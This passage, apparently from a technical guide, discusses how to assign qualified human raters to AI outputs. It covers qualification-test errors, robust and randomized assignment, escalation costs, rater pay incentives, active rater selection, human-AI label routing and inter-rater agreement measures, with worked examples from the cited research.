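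The results are much worse for rare subjects. If only 5% of applicants are qualified, the first test passes 45 qualified people and 190 unqualified ones, and about 529 outputs in 1,000 have no qualified rater.

The same mistake affects the max-flow test. With a load limit of 10, the 340 people who passed seem able to supply 3,400 ratings, more than the 3,000 needed, but the 180 who are really qualified can supply only 1,800. A developer that knows roughly how often unqualified people pass its qualification test should reduce the supply figures to match before deciding that the pool is large enough.

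### Errors that affect a whole subject

The figure of 104 assumes that the test's mistakes fall on raters at random. Suppose instead that everyone who passes is qualified in some subjects and nobody who passes is qualified in others. This could happen if, for example, the answer key for employment law predates a change in the law. If 47% of the raters who passed are still unqualified and the subjects are equally large, about 471 outputs in 1,000 have no qualified rater.

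Random errors and errors that affect whole subjects also need different remedies. Assigning nine raters per output instead of three would cut the number of outputs with no qualified rater from 104 to about 1 if the errors were random, but would leave it at 471 if they affected whole subjects. Longer tests also reduce only random errors, because a test with an outdated answer key is as misleading with 120 questions as with eight. To find errors that affect whole subjects, the developer needs evidence from another source, such as a specialist from outside the pool who takes the test and disputes any answers in the key that look wrong.

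Text matching can produce wrong scores for a whole subject in a similar way. Cousins, Payan and Zick (2023), in *Into the Unknown*, describe authors who choose a keyword that means something else to reviewers in another field, which raises the wrong reviewers' scores. They believe this happens often but leave it to others to measure.

If every rater's score for an output is too high by the same amount, the total-score assignment doesn't change, because the output gets the same number of raters in every possible assignment, but a max-min assignment can get worse. In the three-by-three example from Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, the max-min program assigned output b to rater 3, who scored 0.25 on it, because rater 2 scored 0. If all the scores for b are 0.3 too high, rater 2 appears to score 0.3. The max-min program then assigns rater 2 to b and reports a worst score of 0.3, although the true one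 is 0.

### Shrinking scores towards the group average

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, points out that Smith and Winkler's remedy was a hierarchical Bayesian analysis. In practice this means pulling each rater's result towards the average for similar raters, with the strongest pull on results from short tests. The formula that combined a nurse's profile with her gold questions does this by counting the group's average accuracy m as if it came from n₀ extra gold questions. With m = 0.7 and n₀ = 18, the best of the ten identical raters scores 0.77 on average instead of 0.92. This is still too high because an n₀ of 18 is suited to a group whose raters differ more than these ten do. If the developer estimated n₀ from the results of many such raters, it would find almost no real variation, n₀ would become very large, and all ten would score about 0.7.

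If the developer correctly models how accuracy varies within the group, shrinkage removes the curse completely. The shrunken score then equals the average accuracy of everyone with the same test result, so the rater with the highest score is, on average, as accurate as the score predicts.

Shrinking scores towards a group average doesn't correct an error that affects the whole subject, because the average is wrong too. The choice of group matters for the same reason. A developer that shrinks employment lawyers' scores towards the average for all lawyers may overrate them on Polish cases, which few lawyers handle.

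### Using a lower bound

A more cautious developer can replace each score with a figure that the rater's accuracy very probably exceeds. The table below uses the lower end of the 95% interval, calculated with a uniform prior. A rater who got 7 out of 8 right would score 0.52. The shrunken scores use m = 0.7 and n₀ = 18.

| Gold questions right | Raw score | Shrunken score | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
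| 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 70 of 90 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

Ranking by lower bounds puts a rater with 70 of 90 right above raters with 7 of 8 and even 8 of 8, who would both rank higher on raw scores. It also always puts the eleventh rater, with 80 of 100, above the ten newcomers. Shrinkage alone would still have passed that rater over whenever at least one newcomer got all eight right, which happens 45% of the time.

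Lower bounds also make the entry rule stricter. If a subject requires an accuracy of 0.6, someone who has answered only eight questions must get them all right. A rater whose true accuracy is 0.6 has a 1.7% chance of doing this, but would have an 11% chance of passing if seven correct answers were enough. However, a specialist with an accuracy of 0.9 has only a 43% chance of a perfect score. The developer should give people who narrowly miss the bound more questions before rejecting them, especially in subjects with few candidates.

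The bounds do not eliminate the curse, because about one in forty bounds is too high, and a program that searches for high bounds will find some of those.

A score from text matching isn't based on a count of gold questions, so it needs another kind of bound. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) recommends conformal prediction, which uses any predictor's past errors to put a margin around its output. A developer could take a few hundred rater-output pairs that it has also measured carefully, find a margin that covers the text score's overestimate in all but the worst 10% of them, and subtract that margin from the scores. Subtracting the same margin from every score would leave the total-score assignment unchanged, so the developer should calculate a separate one for each kind of rater, such as people with long and short publication lists. The guarantee holds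 for a typical pair, but not for the pairs that a program picks because their scores are high.

### Planning for the worst plausible scores

Cousins and colleagues apply the idea to the whole table at once. The developer defines a set of plausible score tables, and the program searches for the assignment whose lowest total score across those tables is as high as possible.

If every score has its own interval, and all the scores could be at their lower bounds at once, the problem is easy. Cousins and colleagues prove that the solution is the total-score assignment computed from the lower bounds. They consider this too pessimistic, since the scores are very unlikely to all be that low.

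They therefore also limit the combined error. Let σ be the typical error of a pair's score. In one version, a table is plausible if

Σ ((true score − estimate) / σ)² ≤ r²

summed over all pairs, where a larger r means more caution. Leaving aside the fact that scores can't go below 0 or above 1, the worst plausible total for an assignment is then

(sum of estimated scores) − r × √(sum of σ²)

with both sums over the assigned pairs only. Suppose nine outputs could go either to nine newcomers, with scores of 0.80 and typical errors of 0.15, or to nine veterans, with scores of 0.77 and typical errors of 0.05. The newcomers have the higher estimated total, 7.20 against 6.93. With r = 2, the worst plausible totals are 7.20 − 0.90 = 6.30 for the newcomers and 6.93 − 0.30 = 6.63 for the veterans, so the robust assignment uses the veterans.

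Cousins and colleagues also prove that if all the typical errors were equal, the robust method would give the same answer as the ordinary one, because the formula would subtract the same amount from every complete assignment. The method is therefore useful only to a developer that knows which of its scores are less reliable.

For more complicated sets the problem is NP-hard. Their algorithm, Robust Reviewer Assignment, finds an approximate answer:

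1. Start with any plausible table and compute its total-score assignment.
2. Find the plausible table that gives the current assignment its lowest total.
3. Shift the assignment slightly towards the pairs that still score well in that table, allowing fractions of a rater.
4. Adjust the fractions so that they meet the quotas and load limits again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the assignment with the best worst-case total.
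6. Treat its fractions as probabilities and draw an assignment of whole raters from them.

### What the robust method gains and costs

Cousins and colleagues tested the method on papers from five years of ICLR. They used the papers' authors as reviewers and computed the scores from keywords, with larger typical errors for people and papers with fewer keywords. Each paper needed three reviewers, so its combined score could be at most 3. The table gives averages per paper:

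| Year | Worst case, total-score | Worst case, robust | Estimated score, total-score | Estimated score, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 1.79 | 1.60 |
| 2019 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 1.84 | 1.61 |
| 2020 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 1.87 | 1.66 |
| 2021 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 1.92 | 1.74 |
| 2022 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 1.91 | 1.72 |

The robust assignment raised the worst case in four of the five years and lowered the estimated score by 9% to 13%. This looks like a poor tradeoff, because in every year the estimated score fell by more than the worst case rose. The worst case is also unlikely. Cousins and colleagues made the set large enough to contain the whole true table with 95% probability, which takes a very large r when there are hundreds of thousands of pairs.

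A second experiment is better evidence for the method because it measures true scores. Cousins and colleagues treated the scores from MIDL 2018 as true and gave the programs noisy copies. They then added reviewers who had a true score of only 0.1 on every paper but much noisier estimates. As the number of these reviewers grew, the total-score program picked the ones whose estimates happened to be high and lost up to about 15% of the best possible total. The robust method kept most of it. The result was similar when some papers had ten mediocre reviewers whose estimated scores were 0.3 too high.

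In both versions the robust program received correct information about which scores were unreliable. A developer may know that scores based on short test records are unreliable, but won't know this about scores based on an outdated answer key if nobody has noticed that the key is outdated. The experiments also did not compare the robust method with a total-score assignment that uses the lower bounds of the scores, which is much simpler and might have avoided the same reviewers. Until somebody makes that comparison, preferably with raters of AI outputs, lower bounds are the sensible first choice.

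Measuring the errors also takes work. Cousins and colleagues show how to build the set from a random sample of pairs whose true scores the organisers can find out. The sample doesn't need to be larger for a larger conference. Their formula adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ) / 2T) to the average squared error, where T is the number of sampled pairs and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. If scores are typically off by 0.15, the average squared error is 0.0225. With 200 pairs and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.087, almost four times the average squared error, and the two are equal only at about 3,000 pairs. Collecting that many takes little work if each sample is one reviewer's bid on a paper, but a lot if each is a long test.

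### Protecting the worst-served output too

Maximizing the worst-case total can still assign some outputs to raters who may be unqualified. If the scores in the three-by-three example were lower bounds, the assignment with the highest worst-case total would still give output b to rater 2, whose score for that output is 0.

When each score has its own interval, the developer can fix this by running the max-min program on the lower bounds. If all the bounds hold, no output's combined score can be lower than the lowest one the program reports. But for 3,000 bounds to hold together with 95% certainty, each has to be much lower. The bound for a rater who got 7 of 8 right drops from 0.52 to about 0.20.

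Lobo, Payan and colleagues (2024) faced the same difficulty in *Fair and Welfare-Efficient Constrained Multi-matchings under Uncertainty*. They combined robustness with max-min protection only for groups of papers, because when the table is large and uncertain, the guaranteed score of the worst-served single paper falls to zero. The false-coverage example shows why, since even with the stricter test, the chance that all 1,000 outputs have at least one qualified rater is about 0.2%.

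Lobo and colleagues' method maximises the average score of the worst-served group. One version uses the least favourable plausible table, and another uses the average over the worst 1% of randomly drawn tables. On reviewers' bids from AAMAS 2015, a conference on autonomous agents, the first version kept 89% of the best total score and the second kept 98%. The data could not show much benefit to groups because the ordinary assignment, which maximises the total score, already served the worst-served group as well as any other method. The researchers also had to create the groups by clustering the papers.

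AI outputs group naturally by subject. Protecting average rater expertise in Polish employment law, for example, would stop a program from assigning the least reliable raters to the whole subject, but an individual reply could still go to people who can't judge it.

A program can also rely less on the exact scores. *Group Fairness in Peer Review* (2024) describes a method that needs only a ranking of the reviewers for each paper. If a faulty test inflates every rater's score in a subject equally, the ranking stays the same. However, even the top-ranked rater may be unqualified, so the method cannot replace a minimum expertise requirement.

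### Assigning raters by lottery

Another defence is to stop any single score from determining an assignment. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes a lottery that caps the chance of any pairing, for example at 50%. The lottery was designed to counter reviewers who misstate their interests to get assigned a particular paper, but it also limits the damage from raters who exaggerate their expertise to get better-paid work.

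The lottery has two stages. First, the program solves the total-score problem with fractions of a rater allowed, and with the extra condition that no fraction may exceed the cap. It treats each fraction as a probability. It then turns the fractions into a real assignment:

1. Find a loop of pairs that still have fractions, such as rater 1 with output a, output a with rater 2, rater 2 with output b, and output b with rater 1.
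2. Going round the loop, raise one fraction and lower the next by the same amount, until one of them reaches 0 or 1. The program could also start by lowering, so it picks between the two directions at random, with odds that preserve every pair's original probability.
3. Repeat until every pair is at 0 or 1.

Every possible draw meets the quotas and load limits. On data reconstructed from ICLR 2018, a cap of 50% kept 90.8% of the best total score. A looser cap lowers the score less, and NeurIPS organisers gave up 2% with a cap of 90%.

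Jecmen and colleagues also simulated a dishonest reviewer who bids on only one paper. Under the ordinary program, a dishonest bid raised the chance of getting the paper from 0% to 100% for the reviewer with the eighth-best text match, and to more than 25% even for the hundredth-best. The lottery capped the chance at 50%.

The program can also keep people from the same group off the same paper. With reviewers in random groups of 15, this lowered assignment quality no more than the cap alone did, and with three very large groups it lowered quality by less than 1%. A developer could use this rule to separate raters who trained at the same hospital or passed the same doubtful test, so that one shared error doesn't affect all of an output's ratings.

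The cap can leave an output without enough qualified raters where specialists are scarce. An output with a quota of three and a cap of 50% needs at least six eligible raters. If only four people can judge the dismissal reply, the program has to use unqualified raters or leave places empty, so the developer should lift the cap for such outputs.

Jecmen and colleagues also define a max-min version, but it maximizes the lowest expected score among the outputs, not the lowest score in each draw. Outputs a and b could each have an expected score of 0.5 even though every draw leaves one of them with a score of 0, as with the half-raters in the three-by-three example.

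### Estimating what another policy would have done

A lottery also produces data for comparing assignment policies. If a program sometimes sends cardiology answers to nurses instead of always sending them to physicians, the developer can learn how well nurses judge them and estimate the results of a policy it has never used.

Suppose a lottery gives each of 100 answers to a physician or a generalist with equal probability. The physicians judge 45 of their 50 correctly, and the generalists 30 of theirs. The developer wants to know what would have happened if physicians had received 80% of the answers. It weights each rating by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, which is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for physicians and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for generalists:

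estimated accuracy = (45 × 1.6 + 30 × 0.4) / 100 = 84%

The ratings come from a real draw, so chance errors in the expertise scores don't inflate the estimate. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) adds the condition that the developer must choose the new policy without looking at the outcomes used to evaluate it.

*Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) applied this weighting to two events that had used the lottery, the 2021 privacy workshop TPDP (95 papers) and the AI conference AAAI 2022 (8,450 papers). The paper measured quality by the expertise that reviewers reported after reading their assigned papers. At TPDP, relying more on text matching and less on reviewers' bids would have raised reported expertise. At AAAI, relying much less on text matching than on subject areas would have lowered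 reported expertise, but the effect of relying more on text matching was unclear.

They also estimated that without the lottery, reviewers' reported expertise would have been about the same at the workshop and only slightly higher at AAAI. This suggests that the loss in expected score overstates the loss in quality. If scores are noisy, the top-scoring pairs are better than the others by less than their scores indicate, so giving some of them up lowers quality only a little. Reviewers' opinions of their own expertise are an imperfect measure, but a developer with gold questions could measure the lottery's effect on quality by checking raters' answers against verified ones.

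The weighting fails for any pair that the lottery could never have drawn. For these pairs, Saveski and colleagues set upper and lower limits on the missing answers. At AAAI, the limits were too wide to be useful when the researchers assumed only that the answers fell within the questionnaire's scale. They got narrower limits by assuming that a pair with better scores on every measure would produce at least as good a review. This assumption held for 76% of the comparable pairs they could check at AAAI and 80% at the workshop.

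The gaps are largest where specialists are scarce. If only two people in the pool can judge Polish employment law and every reply needs both, the lottery always picks the same two. The developer can then learn about other raters only by asking them for extra ratings that don't count towards the quota.

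## Changing the assignment while the work is under way

Even a carefully computed assignment sends some outputs to the wrong raters, because some tags and expertise scores are wrong. Once work starts, raters reveal some of these mistakes by skipping an output, reporting low confidence or contradicting each other. The developer can then change who sees the output next.

### Skips, doubts and disagreements

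A skipped output still needs a rating, and the reason for the skip determines who should give it. If a nurse returns the Polish dismissal reply because she knows no employment law, the developer should add the missing tag and reassign the reply to a lawyer. If a lawyer returns it as too difficult, a similar lawyer may well do the same, so the developer should send it to a senior specialist. The rating form therefore needs a required field for the reason.

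An output that goes back into the queue each time a rater skips it tends to end up with someone who overestimates their own ability. Suppose four out of five unqualified raters would skip it. Once five of them have had the chance to rate it, there is a 67% probability that at least one has done so. After a second skip, a person should therefore choose the next rater.

When a rater reports low confidence, the output should go to an extra rater who doesn't see the first rating. The extra rating is worth paying for only if the first rater's confidence tracks their accuracy, which you can check with gold questions. Low confidence is a useful warning from a rater who is right on 92% of the answers they felt sure about and 65% of the rest, but not from one who is right on 80% of both.

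When two raters disagree about a fact, another rater has to adjudicate, or settle the disagreement. A third generalist can do this for a holiday email, but a senior employment lawyer is better for the dismissal reply because they can read both raters' reasons and identify the point of law in dispute. The adjudicator should record their own verdict before reading the reasons. Otherwise, the more persuasive rater may win, much as the more domineering one did at GlobalLogic. If the raters disagree about whether the tone is too blunt, the developer should record the disagreement instead of having it settled.

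### What escalation costs

Suppose a developer has 1,000 outputs to rate, and each rating costs $10 from a generalist or $60 from an expert. Having experts rate every output costs $60,000. If generalists rate every output and escalate 15% to experts, the total is $10,000 + $9,000 = $19,000. Escalation is cheaper as long as generalists pass on less than about 83% of outputs.

What the developer loses in accuracy depends on which outputs the generalists escalate. In this example, generalists working alone would get 150 outputs wrong, and experts get 5% wrong:

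| Method | Cost | Wrong ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Expert for every output | $60,000 | 50 |
| 15% escalated, including 100 of the generalists' 150 errors | $19,000 | about 58 |
| 15% escalated, including 30 of the 150 errors | $19,000 | about 128 |
| Generalists only | $10,000 | 150 |

Escalation is nearly as accurate as using experts throughout, for about a third of the price, if generalists usually notice when they aren't qualified to rate an output. But if they overlook mistakes because the writing is fluent, they escalate the wrong outputs. To check, the developer can pay experts $6,000 to rate a random 100 of the outputs that nobody escalated. The experts would find about 6 wrong ratings if generalists usually notice when they aren't qualified, and about 14 if they don't.

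The developer also has to reserve the experts' time before work begins. If escalations are unrelated, 175 reserved places are enough for about 99% of such batches. But escalations often come in clusters, for example when a change in the law produces a hundred similar questions in a week. A subject with few experts therefore needs a larger reserve.

### Pay and time limits that discourage skipping

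Paying raters per task rewards guessing. Suppose a rating pays $8 and normally takes 15 minutes, which works out to $32 an hour. A rater reads an output for three minutes and realises they can't judge it. Skipping it pays nothing. Guessing takes two more minutes and earns $8 for five minutes' work, or $96 an hour, so the rater earns more per hour by guessing on outputs they can't judge than by carefully rating those they can.

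Paying $1.60 for the three minutes of reading is fairer but doesn't remove the temptation to guess. An honest rater who spends the two minutes saved on other work earns about $2.67 in the five minutes it takes a guesser to earn $8. Hourly pay removes the temptation, unless the employer also sets a target for tasks per hour.

Time limits have a similar effect. If a rater with a 15-minute limit takes 12 minutes to discover that an answer depends on an unfamiliar statute, they have three minutes left to submit an evaluation. They need to be able to return the output at that point without losing pay or standing.

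Some crowdsourcing practices penalise skipping even more. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) mentions that requesters can stop workers from abandoning a batch halfway by paying only for completed batches. With 20 outputs at $8 each, one honest skip would then cost the rater $160. Higher pay may not help either, since the paper cites an experiment by Mason and Watts in which it brought faster responses but not better ones.

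If skips are paid, some raters will skip outputs that are merely tedious. The developer can catch this by checking whether equally qualified people rate the skipped outputs without difficulty. It can also test whether raters evaluate outputs they aren't qualified to judge by occasionally giving them one far outside their field, which they should skip.

### The expertise problem

Skips and disagreements correct one output at a time. A developer can also use the incoming ratings to learn whom to ask in future.

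Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, measured the benefit of asking the right rater. They trained simulated agents to balance a pole on a cart and to walk on two legs, using comparisons between clips of the agents' movements. Four artificial raters made the comparisons. Each judged one kind of movement reliably and became less reliable the more a clip differed from it.

The starting point was PEBBLE, an existing training method that chooses raters at random. It ran here with disputed pairs of clips, meaning pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed. The table shows the agents' final scores, averaged over five runs:

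| Rater and pairs of clips | Pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random rater, disputed pairs | 396 | 259 |
| Most expert rater, disputed pairs | 756 | 890 |
| Most expert rater, similar pairs | 580 | 950 |
| Most expert rater, similar and disputed pairs | 794 | 939 |

Choosing the most expert rater more than tripled the walking score. The gain on the pole task is less certain, because scores there varied by more than 300 points between runs.

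Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried pairing similar clips because the two clips in a pair can fall under different specialities, and then none of the four raters judges the pair well. The same problem arises when one chatbot reply argues from employment law and the other from medicine. On the pole task, however, choosing pairs by similarity alone lowered the score, possibly because comparing near-identical clips adds little information for training the reward model.

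The program in this experiment had each rater's true reliability on every pair. The results therefore show how much perfect expertise scores would help, and a developer with estimated scores can expect a smaller benefit. Daniels-Koch and Freedman point out that nobody can directly observe these values in real people, and say their first attempts suggested that learning them would be hard.

### When a less reliable rater is more informative

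Asking the most reliable rater available seems obviously right, but Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found that it often isn't. ("Teacher" is their word for a rater.) They used the formula in which a rater's reliability β multiplies the difference between two rewards. Suppose response A is better than B, and the developer wants to know by how much:

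| Rater | Picks A if its lead is 1 | Picks A if its lead is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 73% | 88% |
| β = 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The second rater almost always picks the better response, whether its lead is small or large, so their choices show which response is better but little about how much better. The first rater makes fewer mistakes as the lead grows, so how often they make mistakes over many comparisons shows how large the lead is.

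Barnett and colleagues wrote a program that learns a reward function and selects a rater for each question. For each available rater, it calculates how accurate its estimate would be, on average, after one answer from that rater, then selects the rater who would improve the estimate most. They tested it on 21 simulated raters, with β from 0 to 4, who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options. Over 100 questions, repeated with 100 different reward functions, the program learned the rewards more accurately than programs that always used the most reliable rater or chose raters at random. It selected reliable raters first, to find out which features people liked, and then less reliable ones, to measure how much people liked those features.

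This result doesn't justify giving medical answers to raters who don't know medicine. If the developer only needs to know which of two drug doses is correct, the more reliable rater is always at least as good. The result also assumes that mistakes become rarer as the difference grows, which isn't true when raters believe a popular myth. The program also needs an accurate β for each rater. If a rater's true β is 0.5 but the developer believes it is 1, the program will estimate a lead of 2 as a lead of 1. Asking a reliable rater how much better A is would often be simpler.

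### Active teacher selection

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) adds cost and timing. At each step, its program either acts on its current estimates or pays a rater for more information. In the main example, the program recommends AI conferences to a student. The conferences publish different mixes of three kinds of paper. The program never observes how useful each kind is to the student, but it can have professors compare two kinds. Each professor has a reliability β and a fee.

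The method, active teacher selection, works as follows:

1. Assign a probability to each possible set of values for the kinds of paper, and to each possible mix at each conference.
2. Use those probabilities to simulate many sequences of future choices and answers.
3. Take the action with the highest expected long-run value after fees, which may be a recommendation or a question to a particular professor.
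4. Update the probabilities with the result and repeat.

Freedman and colleagues ran active selection on 20 versions of the problem, 25 times each, for 1,000 steps per run. They compared it with programs that mixed random recommendations with questions to one professor for the first 50, 100 or 200 steps, then stopped learning. Active selection earned the most and estimated the values most accurately, although the other programs also usually found the best conference. When active selection could decide when to ask but the professor was chosen at random, it typically failed to find the best conference.

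The professors in this test make the benefit look larger than it might be in practice. Their β values were 0, 0.01 and 50, and the comparison programs had to use the professor with 0.01, who picks the better kind of paper only 52% of the time even when it is worth 8 and the other kind is worth 1. A few gold questions would have ruled out both weak professors.

A second test included realistic prices. The "raters" were three ways of detecting COVID-19 in a simulated vaccine trial: a symptom survey at $1.20, an antigen test at $42 and a PCR test at $62. Active selection found the best vaccine with few tests. The programs with a fixed learning phase also found it but spent too much on testing. A program that never tested anyone earned slightly more than active selection because it had no testing costs, but it didn't identify the best vaccine.

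Freedman and colleagues also show how to estimate β from a rater's choices on a pair whose better item is known, in effect a gold question. If the rater picks that item with probability P, the voting weight ln(P / (1 − P)) equals β times the difference in reward between the two items, so a rater with twice the weight on the same pair has twice the β. Estimating P takes repeated choices, but a person who sees the same pair again will remember their last answer, so the developer would need many pairs of similar difficulty.

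The method has two further limits for a developer. It gives each rater a single β for all subjects, and its program tracks every possible set of rewards, which is feasible for three kinds of paper but not for a reward model that scores arbitrary text. Freedman and colleagues say a neural network would need approximate methods.

### Good raters who never get a second chance

Adapting the assignment to early results can make early mistakes permanent. Suppose a developer stops using anyone who gets fewer than 7 of their first 10 gold questions right. About 12% of raters with a true accuracy of 0.8 will fail, and 38% of raters with an accuracy of 0.6 will pass. The developer can still discover its mistake about the weak raters who pass, because they go on working, but it gets no more evidence about the good raters who fail, so their low scores never change.

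Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of raters' reliability could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, and that a biased estimate would lead the program to ask some groups too rarely. They suggest auditing the estimates and setting fairness rules for assigning questions. Estimates based on agreement between raters could similarly underrate specialists who contradict a popular myth.

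With a second ten-question test and the same pass mark, the developer would exclude 1.5% of good raters instead of 12%, but would admit 62% of weak raters instead of 38%. The second test should therefore be longer. The developer can also keep giving low-scoring raters a few extra outputs that don't count towards the quota, and have specialists check their answers.

### The case for deciding everything in advance

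Adapting the assignment also complicates the system, and Karger and colleagues give a theoretical reason to doubt that it is worth the trouble. Their scheme assigns outputs to raters at random, with the same number of raters for every output and the same number of outputs for every rater. An algorithm then gives more weight to raters who agree with the others, much as Dawid and Skene's method does.

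For an accepted error rate ε, the number of ratings each output needs is proportional to

(1/q) × ln(1/ε)

where q is the average of (2p − 1)² over all raters, and p is a rater's accuracy. If everyone has an accuracy of 0.9, q is 0.64. At 0.7 it is 0.16, so the weaker group needs four times as many ratings. Karger and colleagues prove that with the least favourable mix of raters, even the best adaptive method can improve on their random assignment only by a constant factor.

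That factor could be large, though. With q = 0.16 and an error rate of 5%, their guarantee for the random assignment requires about 738 ratings per output, while their proven minimum for any fixed assignment is about 7. An adaptive method that halved the number of ratings would not contradict the theorem.

The proof also assumes that raters do one batch and never return, as on an anonymous crowdsourcing site, so the developer can't give more work to the good ones. Karger and colleagues say that their result depends strongly on this assumption, and that getting the full benefit of adapting the assignment would require a reliable reputation system. Companies that pay known people to rate AI outputs can build such a system.

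Karger and colleagues found an exception even when raters never return. Suppose some raters are perfect and the rest guess. The developer gives the same 20 yes-or-no questions to one new rater after another until two agree on every answer. Two guessers would agree on all 20 about once in a million pairs, so the matching answers are almost certainly correct. This method works only if some raters never make mistakes.

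The other important assumption is that all questions are equally difficult. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, drop it and find that adapting can save a lot. They measure an output's clarity as λ = (2a − 1)², where a is the share of perfectly careful raters who would say yes. Suppose 80% of outputs have a λ of 0.64, which means that careful raters split 90 to 10, and 20% have a λ of 0.04, a split of 60 to 40. A fixed assignment must give every output enough ratings for the unclear ones. An adaptive one needs a budget that depends on an average of λ:

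1 / (0.8/0.64 + 0.2/0.04) = 0.16

This is four times the lowest λ, so leaving constant factors aside, the fixed assignment costs four times as much.

Khetan and Oh's method collects a few ratings for every output, accepts the verdicts that clear a confidence threshold and sends the rest to more raters in the next round. In this example, each later round would collect 16 times as many ratings per output as the first. This resembles escalation, except that the later raters are no more expert than the earlier ones. Khetan and Oh define the correct answer as the one most of the crowd would give, so their guarantee doesn't protect against a false belief that most raters share, and the method would accept a clear but mistaken majority verdict in the first round.

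Each round also adds delay, since the next one can't start until enough ratings have arrived. If a round takes a day, three rounds take three days, whereas a fixed assignment could collect all the ratings at once. The delay matters much more for a model due for release on Friday than for an annual evaluation report. A sensible compromise is to fix the first assignment in advance and change it only for outputs that raters skip or disagree on.

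### Dividing the work between people and AI judges

AI models can also judge outputs, so a developer can save scarce human raters for the cases where they help most.

*Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a router, a program that decides whether a person or a language model labels each comparison. The researchers collected over 10,000 comparisons labelled by both people and GPT-4. They trained reward models on different mixtures of these labels and scored each model on RewardBench, a test of reward models. They then fitted a regression to predict that score from how many comparisons of each type used human labels. Types included comparisons with long prompts and those with similar responses. The router simulates many possible mixtures and picks the one with the highest predicted score.

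A reward model trained with human labels on about 37% of the items beat one trained entirely on human labels. Miranda reports similar patterns on other datasets. Human labels helped most when a prompt raised moderate safety concerns or was moderately complex. One explanation Miranda offers is that simple items don't need a person and that very complex ones may be just as hard for people. The human labellers were crowdworkers, however, so the result doesn't justify keeping the most complex medical answers from physicians.

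In Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, the router looks for individual labels that are likely to be wrong:

1. An AI model labels every pair of responses.
2. A reward model trains on those labels and then scores the same pairs.
3. The program reverses the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly, and sends people the next most doubtful ones.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the AI labels that look safe. The program then repeats the process from the scoring stage.

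Xu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on chatbot conversations and on summaries. Accuracy here means agreement with the datasets' existing human labels:

| | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels used, as a share of the dataset | 6% | 7% |
| Accuracy of GPT-4o's labels | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy after targeted human labelling | 89.6% | 88.0% |

Each human label on a carefully chosen pair raised accuracy 15.9 times as much as a label on a randomly chosen pair for conversations, and 5.3 times as much for summaries. Several rounds of labeling worked better than one, by up to 4.2 percentage points, but Xu and colleagues recommend only about two large batches because each round requires computing time and another wait for raters.

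Language models trained on the resulting labels also did slightly better than models trained on all the human labels. On conversations, their responses beat those of a common baseline model 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for the models trained on all the human labels. An AI model judged the responses, so the results don't show that people would prefer them. The experiment also treated the existing human labels as correct, whether or not the people who gave them were qualified.

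### Mistakes the router is confident about

A router saves money by sending fewer outputs to people, so its confident errors do the most harm. Suppose the AI judge treats the myth about notice periods as fact and approves most replies that repeat it. The reward model then learns to favour those replies. Xu and colleagues' method would treat the approvals as safe and send none of them to a person. If the AI judge happened to label a few such replies correctly, the reward model would contradict those labels, and the program might reverse them without human review.

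Xu and colleagues ask people to check a sample of the confident labels to catch a general mismatch between the AI judge and the user, but the sample contains less than 0.1% of the pairs. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, that is fewer than 100 checks. If 1% of the confident labels are wrong, 100 random checks have a 37% chance of finding no errors. If the checks found one error, agreement would still be 99%, and few developers would investigate.

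Sampling by subject makes such errors much easier to find. Suppose employment law accounts for 2% of the confident labels and half of those are wrong. A random sample of 100 confident labels would contain about one of these errors, whereas a sample of 20 from employment law alone would contain about ten. An employment lawyer has to check the sample without seeing the AI's verdict first. For outputs with a high harm tag, such as drug doses, the developer should use qualified people however confident the router is.

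## Checking the finished ratings

Once the ratings are in, developers need to know whether they can rely on them. They usually start by measuring how often raters agreed, since this requires no verified answers.

### Four measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of outputs on which two raters gave the same verdict. It can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose raters A and B each approve 90 of 100 outputs and agree on 84:

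| | B approves | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A approves | 82 | 8 |
| A rejects | 8 | 2 |

Two people who each approved 90% of outputs at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The kappa of 0.11 describes these raters better than the 84% agreement does, because B rejected only two of the ten outputs that A rejected. If the raters are supposed to catch bad answers, at least one of them is doing it badly.

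On a seven-point scale, ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between 6 and 7 the same as one between 1 and 7. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily, usually by squaring them, so a six-point gap counts 36 times as much as a one-point gap.

Kappa in this form needs two raters who both judged every output. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of raters and copes with missing ratings:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

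For numerical scores, developers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the common single-rater version as the fraction of the variance in scores that comes from genuine differences between items:

ICC = variance between outputs / (variance between outputs + variance between raters + leftover variance)

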